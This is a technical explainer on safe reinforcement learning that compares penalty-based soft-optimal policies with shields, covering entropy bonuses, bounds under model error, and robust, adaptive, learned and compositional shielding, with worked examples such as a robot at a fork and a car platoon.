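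The exact result in *Safe Value Functions* applies only when the allowed risk is zero. With a limit like the 2% at the fork, no penalty makes the right policy the only optimal one.

### What the entropy bonus changes

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues extend this analysis to policies with an entropy bonus. Since no finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe, they prove a weaker result, again for deterministic dynamics. A policy is δ-safe if it gives each action that leads out of the winning region a probability of at most δ. For any temperature and any δ above zero, the optimal policy is δ-safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. Raising the penalty further can also bring the policy as close as desired to the one that is optimal under the hard constraint.

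The proof bounds the values of safe and unsafe actions. Every safe action has a value of at least v, whatever the penalty and the temperature. Every unsafe action has a value of at most u₁ + αu₂ − pu₃, where α is the temperature, p is the penalty and the other symbols are constants of the problem. The formula for the soft-optimal policy then gives

π(unsafe action) ≤ exp( (u₁ − v)/α + u₂ − u₃p/α )

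so the policy is delta-safe if

p > (u₁ − v)/u₃ + α ( u₂ + log(1/δ) ) / u₃

The required penalty grows in proportion to the temperature but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so making an unsafe action ten times rarer adds a fixed amount to the penalty. The constant u₃ is the smallest discounted penalty, per unit of p, that can follow an unsafe action. If the system is penalized only when it fails, u₃ shrinks exponentially with the time to failure, as it does without entropy.

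The fork is random, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but its single decision is easy to calculate. At temperature 1, reducing the probability of the short route to one in a million takes a penalty of about 316. Each further tenfold reduction adds 46 to the penalty. If the short route always ended in a fall, a penalty of about 16 would be enough, because the robot would incur it on every short-route trip instead of 5% of them.

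The theorem also shows that the policy's most likely action is always safe once the penalty exceeds some finite value. A system that always takes that action therefore never fails in a deterministic environment. At the fork, the long route becomes the most likely one once the penalty exceeds 40.

### A cliff at high temperature

Massiani and colleagues tested the theory on a small grid with a cliff in the middle of the bottom row and a target in the right-hand column. Each move outside these areas gave a reward of −1. In one version, a fence removed the moves that led into the cliff. Raising the temperature in this version moved the most likely path further from the edge. The policy favors cells with more available moves, and a cell beside the fence offers three instead of four, which reduces its maximum entropy from 1.39 to 1.10.

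Without the fence, only a penalty kept the policy away from the cliff. Raising the penalty made unsafe moves less likely, but raising the temperature made them more likely. The smallest penalty that made the most likely move safe also increased with the temperature, and any fixed penalty failed at a high enough temperature.

One reason is that an agent that falls into the cliff in this grid still collects the full entropy bonus at every step, because it cannot leave but still has four moves to choose between. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, this bonus adds up to about 27.7 times the temperature, or 277 at a temperature of 10. Other benchmarks end the run at a failure, which also ends the bonus and so acts as an additional penalty.

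The effect of a fixed penalty depends strongly on the temperature and on how many value functions are averaged. At the fork, with a penalty of 316, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the probability of the short route from one in a million to one in a thousand. Averaging value functions has the same effect as raising the temperature. To keep the probability at one in a million, the penalty has to be 593 if the robot averages two value functions, and about 2,800 if it averages ten and the other eight assign both routes the same value.

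### Separately trained tasks

The delta-safety theorem concerns a policy trained on the task and the penalty together. A similar bound holds for a sum of separately trained functions in a deterministic environment. Suppose the avoidance term comes from the penalty alone, without an entropy bonus. It is then 0 for every safe action and at most −pγᵀ for every unsafe one. If the task values of two actions in the same state never differ by more than G, the combined policy satisfies

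π(unsafe action) ≤ exp( (G − pγᵀ)/α )

The bound holds even if the sum is inaccurate, so compositional optimism can reduce the robot's reward without breaking the limit at any step. But the engineer has to choose p for the largest G that any future combination of tasks will produce. Suppose someone adds a task at the fork that gives a reward of 20 for using the short route. The penalty of 316 no longer outweighs the reward, and the robot takes the short route on 99.8% of trips. An infinite penalty would have blocked that route however large the new task's reward was.

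### Small probabilities over many steps

Delta-safety limits each decision, while a hard constraint usually covers a whole mission. Suppose one unsafe action is available at every step and the policy takes it with probability δ = 0.0001. In a deterministic environment, leaving the winning region makes failure certain sooner or later. The probability of leaving it within 10,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

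A robot that makes ten decisions per second reaches 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. The risk of a violation is lower if the robot spends most of its time far from danger, and higher if a state has several unsafe actions, because δ limits each action separately.

If k unsafe actions are available at each step of an h-step mission, the probability of leaving the winning region is at most hkδ, so setting δ = ε/(hk) keeps that probability within a limit of ε. For a limit of 1% over 10,000 steps with one unsafe action per step, δ is one in a million. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so making the mission ten times as long raises the penalty by a fixed amount. In a deterministic environment with known constants, a finite penalty can therefore meet a hard limit on the probability of failure.

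This approach works only for missions that end. If the robot keeps facing the same choice forever, it will eventually take the unsafe action, no matter how large the finite penalty is.

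## What happens to each guarantee when the model is wrong?

The penalty that kept a mission within a 1% limit depended on constants that an engineer can calculate only from an exact model of the environment. A shield's guarantee also depends on such a model, and real models are never exact. A model can omit an event, such as a gust from an unusual direction, or give it the wrong probability. Its states can also fail to match the real situation because the model ignores a feature, such as ice on a path, or because a sensor reports the wrong position.

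A combined value function often has no explicit model, but its values describe the environment it was trained in, usually a simulator. If the real environment differs from the simulator, the values are wrong for the same reasons a shield's model would be.

### A missing transition

An absolute shield does not use probabilities, so errors in them do not affect its guarantee. The guarantee holds as long as the model includes every transition that can really occur and the shield receives the correct state.

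A missing transition is more serious. In the water tank example, the model assumes that the level rises by at most 2 litres per second, so the shield lets the policy open the valve at 93 litres. Suppose a worn valve lets in 3 litres per second. After one second the level is 96 litres, and the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, which can bring the level to 102 litres in a tank that holds 100. The only way to prevent an overflow is to break the rule about the valve. The original shield would not intervene after the first second, because the unmodelled rise from 93 to 96 litres sends the game to the paradise state.

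Until the rare event missing from its model happens, a shield behaves exactly as it would with a correct model, so the operator gets no warning. A program can compare each observed transition with the model and brake or land the system at the first mismatch, but this helps only if there is still time to stop.

The guarantee does not disappear completely, because the proof holds until the first event that the model omits. If the omitted events have a total probability of at most η at each step, the probability of failure within h steps is at most

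1 − (1 − η)ʰ ≤ hη

With η at one in a million and ten decisions per second, this comes to 3.5% over an hour.

η is hard to find. A slip with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 trips. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that samples alone cannot prove that a transition is absent, however many there are. A common workaround is to assume that every real transition has at least some minimum probability, so that enough samples can rule out an overlooked transition with high confidence.

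For example, suppose a model has 100 states and 4 actions, and one action has always led to the same next state. At an overall confidence of 95%, the method needs about 1,400 samples of that action to conclude that no other next state is possible if the assumed minimum transition probability is 1%, and about 14,000 if it is 0.1%. That minimum has to come from knowledge of the environment.

### A wrong probability

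Wrong probabilities do affect a probabilistic shield, but there is a limit to how much. Let P be the true transition probabilities and M the model's. The usual measure of their difference is the total variation distance,

½ Σ | P(s′ | s, a) − M(s′ | s, a) |, summed over all next states s′

which is the largest amount by which the two can disagree about the probability of any event. If the model gives a slip a probability of 0.05 and the true value is 0.06, the distance is 0.01. Suppose it is at most η for every state and action.

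Take any policy π. Let fₕ(s) be its true probability of failure within h steps from state s, and gₕ(s) the probability according to the model. For a state that is not itself a failure state, the difference splits into two parts:

fₕ(s) − gₕ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ( fₕ₋₁(s′) − gₕ₋₁(s′) ) + Σ ( P(s′ | s, a) − M(s′ | s, a) ) gₕ₋₁(s′) ]

The first inner sum is an average of the differences that remain after one step, so it cannot exceed the largest difference for h − 1 steps. The second is at most η, because gₕ₋₁ is a probability between 0 and 1. Each step therefore adds at most η. With no steps left there is no difference, so

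| fₕ(s) − gₕ(s) | ≤ hη

A policy that fails with probability at most ε according to the model therefore fails with probability at most ε + hη in reality. The bound also holds for policies with memory, including the shield with safety levels, since the memory can be part of the state. For a shield that checks each action separately, the bound applies to each check, so if the shield allows an action at threshold ε, the lowest achievable true risk after that action is at most ε + hη.

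With a threshold of 5% and a horizon of 20 steps, an error of η = 0.001 raises the limit to 7%, and an error of 0.01 raises it to 25%. Over 10,000 steps, even an error of 0.0001 raises it above 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. To keep the extra risk below 1% over 20 steps, the model has to be accurate to within 0.0005 for every action in every reachable state.

The bound is close to exact when the model leaves out a small risk at every step. If a corridor has no risk in the model but a 0.1% risk per step in reality, the true risk over 20 steps is 1.98%, and the bound gives 2%. The bound is too cautious when the risk is already high. For the drone between two walls, raising the risk per step from 5% to 6% raises the risk over 20 steps from 64% to 71%, while the bound allows an increase of 20 percentage points. The bound also includes errors that don't affect safety, such as a wrong probability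 of drifting left or right in open air.

### A state that does not match reality

Suppose the path at the fork is icy on one day in ten. The short route has a 14% risk of a fall on icy days and 4% on dry days, so the average risk is 5%. A model that leaves out ice gives this average correctly, so a shield with ε = 0.10 allows the short route every day, including icy days, when the risk exceeds the threshold. Collecting more data doesn't help because the estimate just gets closer to 5%. The engineer has to notice that ice matters and add it to the state.

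If the robot cannot detect ice, the shield can allow only actions that are acceptable in every state consistent with what the robot observes. It would block the short route every day, although the risk is within the threshold on nine days out of ten. Könighofer and colleagues note that finding policies for partly observable environments is hard and sometimes impossible for any algorithm. But a shield does not have to allow every safe action, so a conservative shield is still possible.

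Sensor errors can be added to the bound. The shield's table is correct until the first misreading, so if the sensor reports the wrong state with probability at most m at each step, misreadings add at most hm to the failure probability over h steps. With one wrong reading in a thousand, that is at most 2% over 20 steps. But m must bound the error rate in the worst situation. A camera that always misses one kind of obstacle may be 99.9% accurate overall, but near that obstacle m is 1. The shield also gives no protection if the model labels a dangerous state as harmless, as Könighofer and colleagues point out.

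### What errors do to a combined policy

In a soft-optimal policy, the relative probability of two actions depends on the difference between their values:

log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ) = ( Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ) / α

If each Q-value is wrong by at most e, the difference between two actions' Q-values is wrong by at most 2e, and their log-odds shift by at most 2e/α, where α is the temperature. With α = 1 and e = 0.5, an unsafe action can become up to 2.7 times as likely relative to a safe one. With e = 2, the factor can reach 55. Lower temperatures magnify the effect, so with α = 0.1 and e = 0.5 the factor can reach about 22,000. Summing k value functions, each wrong by up to e, can increase the shift to 2ke/α.

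Large penalties make unsafe actions rare, but they also make the policy more sensitive to errors in the model, because they turn small errors in probability into large errors in value. With a penalty of 316, the robot at the fork takes the short route once in a million trips. If it had trained in a simulator where the risk of a fall was 4% instead of 5%, it would overestimate the value of the short route by 3.16 and take it 24 times in a million.

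A missing transition is worse still. If the robot never slipped during training, the avoidance term for the short route is zero, and even an infinite penalty on falls has no effect. The combined policy then fails for the same reason as an absolute shield.

The log-odds bound limits how much the policy can differ from the one that correct values would have produced. It limits the failure rate only if the correct policy's failure rate is also bounded and e is known. In the 10,000-step mission from the previous section, a one-in-a-million probability of the unsafe action at each step kept the total risk at 1%. With e = 2 and a temperature of 1, that probability can rise to 55 in a million, and the total risk to 42%. For values stored in a neural network, e is usually unknown, and it is hardest to measure near failure states because a cautious learner rarely visits them.

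### The fork with the wrong risk

Suppose the model estimates a 5% risk of falling on the short route, but the true risk is 15%. An error this large could easily occur. If the estimate came from 20 trips, a route with a 15% risk would produce at most one fall about 18% of the time.

A shield with ε = 0.10 allows the short route because the model's risk of 5% is below the threshold. A robot that always takes it then falls on 15% of trips, which equals the bound of 0.05 model risk plus 0.10 model error.

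The summed policy, with a temperature of 1 and a penalty of 100, takes the short route on 4.7% of trips. Its values are fixed after training, so it takes the short route just as often when the true risk is higher, and its fall rate rises from 0.24% to 0.71%. With the correct values, the robot would take the short route only about twice in a million trips.

The table also includes a shield with ε = 0.02 and the case where the model is wrong about the long route instead. With either shield, the robot takes the short route whenever the shield allows it.

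| Method | Model correct | Short route really has a 15% risk | Long route really has a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield, ε = 0.10 | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Shield, ε = 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Summed policy | 0.24% | 0.71% | 14.5% |

In the second case, the combined policy does better than the first shield because it already avoided the short route. The model included the danger on that route but underestimated it, and a risk three times as high matters little when the robot seldom goes that way. The shield with ε = 0.10 had no such margin, since it either allows a route or blocks it.

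The advantage disappears when the model wrongly rates a route as safe. The combined policy then takes the dangerous long route on 95% of trips, and the stricter shield makes the robot take it every time. The shield with ε = 0.10 does best here only because it allows the short route. Both methods steer the system towards whatever the model rates as safe, so this kind of error affects nearly every trip.

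### Training without noise, testing with it

The best evidence on how model errors affect penalised soft-optimal policies comes from two simulated robots. Massiani and colleagues trained policies without noise, then added random noise to every action during testing. They used 25 training runs for each temperature and tested each policy for 100 episodes, always taking the policy's most likely action (its mode) rather than sampling one.

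In the first task, a motor balanced a pendulum that started upright. The reward encouraged a lean of 40 degrees, which is too far for the motor to hold, and a fall beyond 90 degrees brought a penalty of 90. The motor accepted commands between −2 and 2, and the noise was uniform between −ε and ε. The table shows the share of episodes without a fall.

| Temperature | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1.2 | ε = 1.6 | ε = 2.0 |
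|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 45% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 92% | 61% |

The entropy bonus explains the trend, as it did in the fenced cliff example. Fewer actions are safe near the point of no return, so a higher temperature keeps the pendulum closer to upright. The extra distance from that point also makes the policy more robust to noise that was absent from training.

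A more upright pendulum is further from its target, so it earns less reward. The second task, a one-legged robot that hops forward, showed a similar trade-off. Its commands ranged from −1 to 1. With noise of up to 0.5, the robot completed 31% of episodes without a failure at temperature 0.1 and 92% at temperature 0.8. At higher temperatures it hopped more slowly, and in some training runs it learned to stand still.

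The hopping results varied widely between training runs, and safety did not always increase with temperature. At temperature 1.0, 11% of episodes ended in failure even without noise. Massiani and colleagues leave a theory of this robustness to future work, so there is no formula for how much noise a policy can withstand.

The results also depend on using the mode, since a higher temperature with the same penalty makes a sampled action more likely to be unsafe. The tests used policies trained on the task and the penalty together, so they are only indirect evidence about value functions trained separately and then combined. They also covered only one kind of model error, noise in the actions, and did not include others such as a new obstacle or a faulty sensor.

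This result differs from the one in Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine's 2022 paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. As Massiani and colleagues describe it, that paper shows that the return of policies trained with an entropy bonus is robust to changes in the environment. It does not show that the policies continue to satisfy a constraint. At the fork without a penalty for falls, raising the risk on the short route from 5% to 15% leaves the average return at −1.24 but increases the fall rate from 4.4% to 13.2%.

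### Shields that use a range of probabilities

A shield can allow for errors in its model by using a range for each probability instead of a single estimate. An MDP with such ranges is called an interval MDP, and a robust MDP is a more general version that allows any set of possible distributions for each action. The shield then uses the worst distribution in the set:

x(s) = minₐ max Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′), where the maximum is over all distributions P in the set

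If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the true risk cannot exceed the calculated one.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the ranges from a fixed dataset, for cases where trying out actions is too dangerous or expensive. With N samples of an action, the margin on each side of the estimate is

√( log(2/δ) / (2N) )

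where δ is the accepted probability that this range misses the true value. To make all the ranges correct at once, they divide the total accepted error probability among the transitions.

At the fork, one fall in 20 trips gives an estimated risk of 5%, with a margin of 30 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the upper limit is 35%. A robust shield with ε = 0.10 therefore blocks the short route, which is correct if the true risk is 15%. If the true risk is 5%, the shield needs about 740 trips before the margin is narrow enough to allow the route. If the 95% confidence must hold for 1,000 uncertain transitions at once, it needs about 2,100 samples of that action. Higher confidence takes relatively few extra samples because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but halving the margin takes four times as much data.

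One method combines a shield with safe policy improvement, which uses a dataset to find a policy likely to perform better than the one that produced the data. In tests on four benchmarks, the shield improved average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce. The method assumes that the engineer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, so it handles wrong probabilities but not missing transitions. The shield checks each decision separately, so the risk over a whole run can still exceed the threshold.

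*Robust Shielding* limits the risk over the whole run. It extends the shield with safety levels and requires the risk budget to be sufficient under the worst distribution in the set. Suppose the data place the risk on the short route between 3% and 8%, and the limit is 2% per trip. The policy can take the short route on 0.02/0.08 = 25% of trips, compared with 40% if the risk were known to be 5%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows stays within the limit for every model in the set. Under some technical conditions, the shield also allows every policy with that property, so it isn't more restrictive than the uncertainty requires.

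The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and *Pac-Man*, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state and an overall confidence of 95%. A shield that used the most likely probabilities, without a range, often earned a high reward but frequently broke the safety limit when it had few or moderately many samples. The robust shields met the limit in every case that could be evaluated. With few samples they earned less reward, and in one version of *Pac-Man* the ranges were at first too wide to build a shield. As the number of samples grew, the robust shields' reward approached that of a shield with the exact model.

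The experiments used three training runs and 15 test episodes per evaluation. That is too few to confirm small failure probabilities, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests. The samples also came from a simulator. The guarantee applies to the real system only if the simulator matches it or the samples come from the system itself.

The chance that the ranges are wrong adds to the risk of failure. With 95% confidence in the ranges and a limit of 1%, the overall probability of failure can be as high as about 6%. A hard limit of 1% therefore requires a much higher confidence level. For the model with 1,000 transitions, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes about 37% more data.

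The product hη remains, because small margins at each step add up over long runs. A robust shield accounts for them in advance and blocks more actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have a similar product in their bound on the reward a robust shield can lose.

An engineer could apply the same idea to a combined value function by training the avoidance term with the upper end of each range. At the fork, using 35% instead of 5% would almost eliminate the short route. It would need the same data as a robust shield.

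### Updating a shield during training

Collecting thousands of samples before training may be unsafe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) describes a method in which the learner collects them while a shield is already active. The method requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. After every 1,000 episodes, it estimates new ranges for these probabilities from the data and computes a new shield. If no action meets the safety threshold, the shield allows only actions nearly as safe as the safest one.

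A robust shield can prevent the learner from collecting the data that would make the shield less cautious. An untried safe action looks as dangerous as an unsafe one, so the shield blocks both. In one study, the learner therefore made 5% of its choices at random from all actions, including blocked ones. The study also tested an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest probabilities in each estimated range. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic one allows it.

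The experiments consisted of 100 repetitions in each of five simulated environments. In one, an agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing. The final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with the standard adaptive shield, which was robust. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent crashed in 4.5% of episodes but earned more than twice as much reward as with the adaptive shield.

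The robust version wasn't always safer. In an aircraft task, the agent had to avoid another plane that changed altitude at random. The final policy failed in 8.3% of episodes, above the shield's 5% threshold, and the shield mostly had to rely on its fallback rule. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often. The data narrowed the ranges for that route, so it looked safer than rarely tried routes, and the robust shield kept the agent on it. An optimistic shield left the agent free to explore alternatives.

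More frequent updates also had mixed effects. Computing a new shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the failure rate in the aircraft task from 7.0% to 12.9%. In the gravity task, it cut the failure rate from 8.2% to zero, but the reward fell from 12.92 to −2.32. Each update also changes the environment the learner faces, so the earlier convergence argument, which assumes a fixed shield, no longer applies directly. In three environments, the reward dropped after the first update and then recovered.

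The shield's horizon mattered more than the data in a test with two roads, each 100 steps long. One road was safe, and the other offered more reward but carried a risk that appeared late. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the shield allowed the risky road and 40.1% of episodes failed, the same as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, no episodes failed. Better probabilities would not have prevented the failures at shorter horizons, because the danger lay beyond the steps the shield examined.

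These results do not provide a hard guarantee. The standard version uses an estimation method that has no guarantee for finite data. Another version has such a guarantee, but its ranges were sometimes too wide to be useful. The random choices can also bypass the shield during training, so failures remain possible even when the ranges are correct.

The method also assumes that the environment doesn't change. If it does, old data can make the ranges narrow and wrong. The online shields described earlier build a new model during operation, so they can include a robot that has just entered the corridor. They still need correct rules for how that robot can move. Könighofer and colleagues also describe an approach by Nathan Fulton and colleagues, in which engineers prepare several models in advance and the system selects among them based on what it observes. This can handle a missing transition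 if at least one of the models includes it.

### Shields learned without a model

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a shield for groups of cooperating agents without a model or a definition of what is unsafe. The shield learns from records of which actions caused safety violations, so it needs only a signal when a violation occurs. Each agent has a neural network that gives every action a score between 0 and 1, and the shield allows actions with a score above 0.5. The scores are divided by the highest one, so at least one action always scores 1 and is allowed.

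The design guarantees that any combination of allowed actions is safe, but only if the networks have learned the violations correctly. The agents have to commit violations to produce the data the networks learn from. In experiments with a navigation task and a cooking game, the method significantly reduced violations while largely preserving the agents' ability to earn reward, but these results don't guarantee a limit on violations.

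Melcer and colleagues also assume that every state has at least one safe action. This excludes the car that is too close to the cliff to stop, because every action leads to a crash. Their shield learns only which actions cause an immediate violation, so it would not block the acceleration, a few seconds earlier, that made the crash unavoidable. They note that environments without momentum usually satisfy the assumption and leave the others as an open problem. To protect a fast vehicle, such a shield would have to predict several steps ahead, which again requires some model of how the vehicle moves.

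## How much modelling does each method need, and how does it scale?

Computing a shield that predicts several steps ahead requires a model of how the system moves, which someone has to build first. A composed value function replaces most of this modelling with training, which has its own requirements.

### What the engineer has to supply

To compute a shield, an engineer needs a specification of what must never happen, a label for each state that violates it, and a model of every transition that affects safety. If the shield is probabilistic, the model must also include the probability of each of these transitions, or a range for it.

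The shield's model can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. For example, Könighofer and colleagues describe a delivery drone whose shield can ignore the temperature and the position of the goal. Suppose the drone flies on a grid of 36 cells, the goal can be in any of them, and a thermometer shows one of ten levels. The full model has 36 × 36 × 10 = 12,960 states, but the shield needs only 36. The policy can still use the other features. But the engineer has to be sure that a feature is irrelevant to safety before leaving it out. If cold weather puts ice on the rotors, a model without temperature has the same flaw as the model of the fork that left out ice on the path.

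An avoidance term requires no written model, but the learner has to experience failures, in a simulator or in recorded data. Learned shields have the same requirement. At the fork, 59 trips on the short route give a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. If the risk were one in 10,000, the same chance would take about 30,000 trips. An absolute shield requires knowing only that a fall is possible, which an engineer may know without observing one.

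The designer also has to choose the size of the penalty. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) trained a group of simulated cars without a shield. They started with a penalty of 100 for each unsafe step, doubled it until safety began to get worse again, and settled on 1,600. For a simulated chemical plant, the same procedure led to 25,600. These were the fifth and ninth values they tried, and each value requires another round of training. Even with the chosen penalty, the cars violated the safety constraint in a significant number of test runs. These policies learned the task and the penalty together, but a separately trained avoidance term also requires the designer to choose a penalty.

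Finally, the component tasks must have the same dynamics. If one value function is learned on a dry path and another on an icy path, their sum is not accurate for either path.

### Why the number of states grows so fast

Computing a shield takes time proportional to the size of the model, and every new variable multiplies the number of states.

Brorholt and colleagues study cars driving in a line, called a platoon. Each car has a velocity between −10 and 20 metres per second and changes it by −2, 0 or 2 every second. The distance between neighbouring cars has to stay above 0 and below 200 metres. If each velocity takes 16 values and each distance about 200, two cars have 16 × 16 × 200 = 51,200 states, three cars have about 160 million and ten cars have about 6 × 10³². The front car follows a random rule, so a shield for the whole platoon would also have to consider 3⁹ = 19,683 combined actions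 of the other nine. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, far fewer than ten cars require.

Shields scale even worse when the state is only partly observable. The shield then has to track the set of states the system could be in, and n states have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. For 20 states, that is more than a million.

A neural network doesn't need a list of states. Van Niekerk and colleagues trained their value functions directly on images of a game's screen, which has too many possible images to list in a table. But a shield's guarantee comes from checking every state in the model, and there is no equivalent check for a network. Having many variables can also make learning harder. When Brorholt and colleagues trained one policy to control all nine cars, it did not improve with more training, probably because there were too many states and actions.

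Researchers have reduced the computation that shields need by splitting the problem by agent, region or hazard. They then have to show that the separate shields are safe together.

### One shield for each car

In the platoon, each controlled car observes its own velocity, the velocity of the car in front and the distance between them. The cars are numbered from back to front. The simplest approach is to give each car a shield that keeps its distance to the car in front between 0 and 200 metres, whatever the other cars do.

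No such shield exists for any car except the last in line. Nothing in the model stops car 1 from ramming car 2 from behind. After a collision both cars stop and no longer respond to control, so car 2 cannot avoid a crash if car 3 reverses towards it. The environment can therefore force a failure, and the algorithm finds no safe action for car 2. Letting car 2 observe the distance behind it doesn't help, because it still cannot stop car 1.

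Brorholt and colleagues solve this with assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves a large system correct by proving things about its parts. The engineer starts with car 1, which has no car behind it, and builds a shield that guarantees a safe distance to car 2 without assuming anything about the other shields. For car 2, the engineer removes from the model every action that would let car 1 break this guarantee. In the smaller model car 1 never rams car 2, so a shield for car 2 exists. The shield for car 3 relies on the guarantees of cars 1 and 2, and so on up the line.

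The proof compares each shield's model with the real platoon. In the platoon, the shields of the cars behind remove at least as many transitions as the model assumed, and removing transitions cannot create a new way to fail. A car that is safe in the smaller model is therefore also safe in the real platoon. The shields do not exchange messages while the cars drive, because the engineer has already assigned each one its responsibilities.

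Brorholt and colleagues number the agents and let each shield rely only on the guarantees of agents with lower numbers, which prevents circular assumptions. Without this rule, an engineer could build shields for two cars approaching a crossing, each on the assumption that the other prevents collisions. Neither model would then contain collisions, so neither shield would block anything and the cars could crash. Each shield would be correct under its assumption, but neither would have to make the other's assumption true.

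Some systems have no suitable order. On a circular track, for example, every car has another one behind it, so no car can go first. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the need for an order without cycles as a limitation of the method.

Separate shields can also block behaviour that a single central shield would allow. Suppose two robots must not be on a narrow bridge at the same time, and each knows only its own position. Each robot's shield must treat a position as unsafe if any position of the other robot would make it unsafe. Both shields therefore keep their robots off the bridge, although either robot could safely cross alone. Ordering the shields helps, because the engineer can forbid the bridge to one robot and let the other robot's shield rely on that to allow crossing.

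Giving each robot its own list of allowed actions can rule out safe combinations even when every robot observes the full state. If two robots meet head-on, they are safe when both step to their own left or both to their own right. A central shield can allow both pairs of actions. Separate lists cannot, because if each robot may choose either side, one may step left while the other steps right, and they collide. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding* describes an earlier method that starts from one safe pair of actions and adds an action to a robot's list only if every resulting combination is still safe. This method keeps the safety guarantee but loses combinations that are safe only when the robots coordinate.

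The remaining work is to find the guarantees, which Brorholt and colleagues did by hand and call an art. Their second test was a chemical plant with ten storage units that feed each other and two consumers. No unit may exceed its capacity, and units 9 and 10 may not run empty. Unit 9 cannot meet the second requirement alone, because its outside supplier provides too little for the possible demand. They therefore required that no unit run empty, which made separate shields possible but forbids some states that the original specification allowed.

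Computing separate shields takes much less time than computing one central shield. For three cars and distances of up to 200 metres, the computation of a central shield was stopped after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the limit reduced to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and it was reused for all nine controlled cars in the platoon of ten because they have the same dynamics and requirement. The plant needed only two types of shield, which took less than a second.

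The engineer here had to choose the guarantees and their order, which took more modelling than a central shield but much less computation. The guarantee is still absolute as long as every car carries its shield. A human driver who joins the middle of the platoon breaks the assumption behind the shield of the car in front.

### One shield for each region

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the environment instead of the agents. In one of its tests, *Obstacle*, an agent crosses a grid that contains traps. The agent doesn't know exactly where it started, and a move can take it one cell or two. It observes only whether it is in a trap, at the exit or somewhere else.

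A separate shield is computed for each quarter of the grid. The model of a quarter also includes the cells just across its border, where a run ends. During operation, a program tracks all the cells the agent could be in. If these include one cell in the top left quarter and one in the top right, the agent may take only actions that both shields allow.

For *Evade*, in which the agent has to escape from a faster robot, and *Intercept*, in which it has to catch one, the researchers divided the positions of the agent and the robot into quarters, which gives 16 smaller models. The table shows computation times for some of the tests. The researchers stopped any computation after 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

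| Test and grid width | States in the whole model | One shield for everything | Separate shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Obstacle*, 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| *Obstacle*, 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| *Obstacle*, 20 | 401 | Stopped | 1,605 s |
| *Evade*, 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| *Evade*, 16 | Not listed | Stopped | 9,601 s |
| *Intercept*, 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| *Intercept*, 16 | 49,235 | Stopped | 4,601 s |

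How hard a shield is to compute depends on more than the number of states. Computing a single shield was infeasible for *Obstacle*, which has 401 states, but feasible for *Evade*, which has more than 10,000. This is because the agent in *Obstacle* observes so little that the program has to consider many more sets of possible cells.

Carr and colleagues claim that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than a single shield can, but the sizes they list support a gain of about five times. The largest listed model with a single shield has 10,368 states, and the largest with separate shields has 49,235. The largest version of *Evade* may be bigger, but the paper gives no size for it.

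They prove that no run allowed by all the shields enters a failure state, but not that an allowed action always remains. Suppose a car that needs 40 metres to stop approaches the border between two regions, 30 metres from the cliff described earlier. In the model of the region further away, the run ends harmlessly at the border, so that region's shield can let the car cross. The shield for the region beside the cliff then has no safe action to offer. An engineer could close this gap by computing the shields in order, as in the platoon, starting with the one beside the cliff. The model of the other region would then treat every border state from which the car can no longer stop in time as a failure.

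In the tests, agents with separate shields committed no violations during or after training. The researchers chose the divisions by hand to match the shape of each environment. For future work, they suggest automating this by finding weakly connected parts of the model.

### One shield for each obstacle

Sometimes the specification changes while the system runs. A robot in unknown terrain, for example, discovers obstacles only when they come within range of its sensors. Computing a new shield each time may take too long, and preparing one in advance for every possible arrangement of obstacles is impossible.

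Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, divide the area visible to the robot into a 20 by 20 grid and compute in advance a shield for an obstacle in each cell. This takes 400 computations instead of the 2⁴⁰⁰ needed to cover every arrangement of obstacles. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program intersects their shields, keeping only the actions that all of them allow.

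An action that both shields allow keeps the system in each shield's winning region, so it cannot lead to a failure at the next step. But the next state may have no action that both shields allow. This happens in the corridor with the pit and the cart, where summed avoidance terms also failed.

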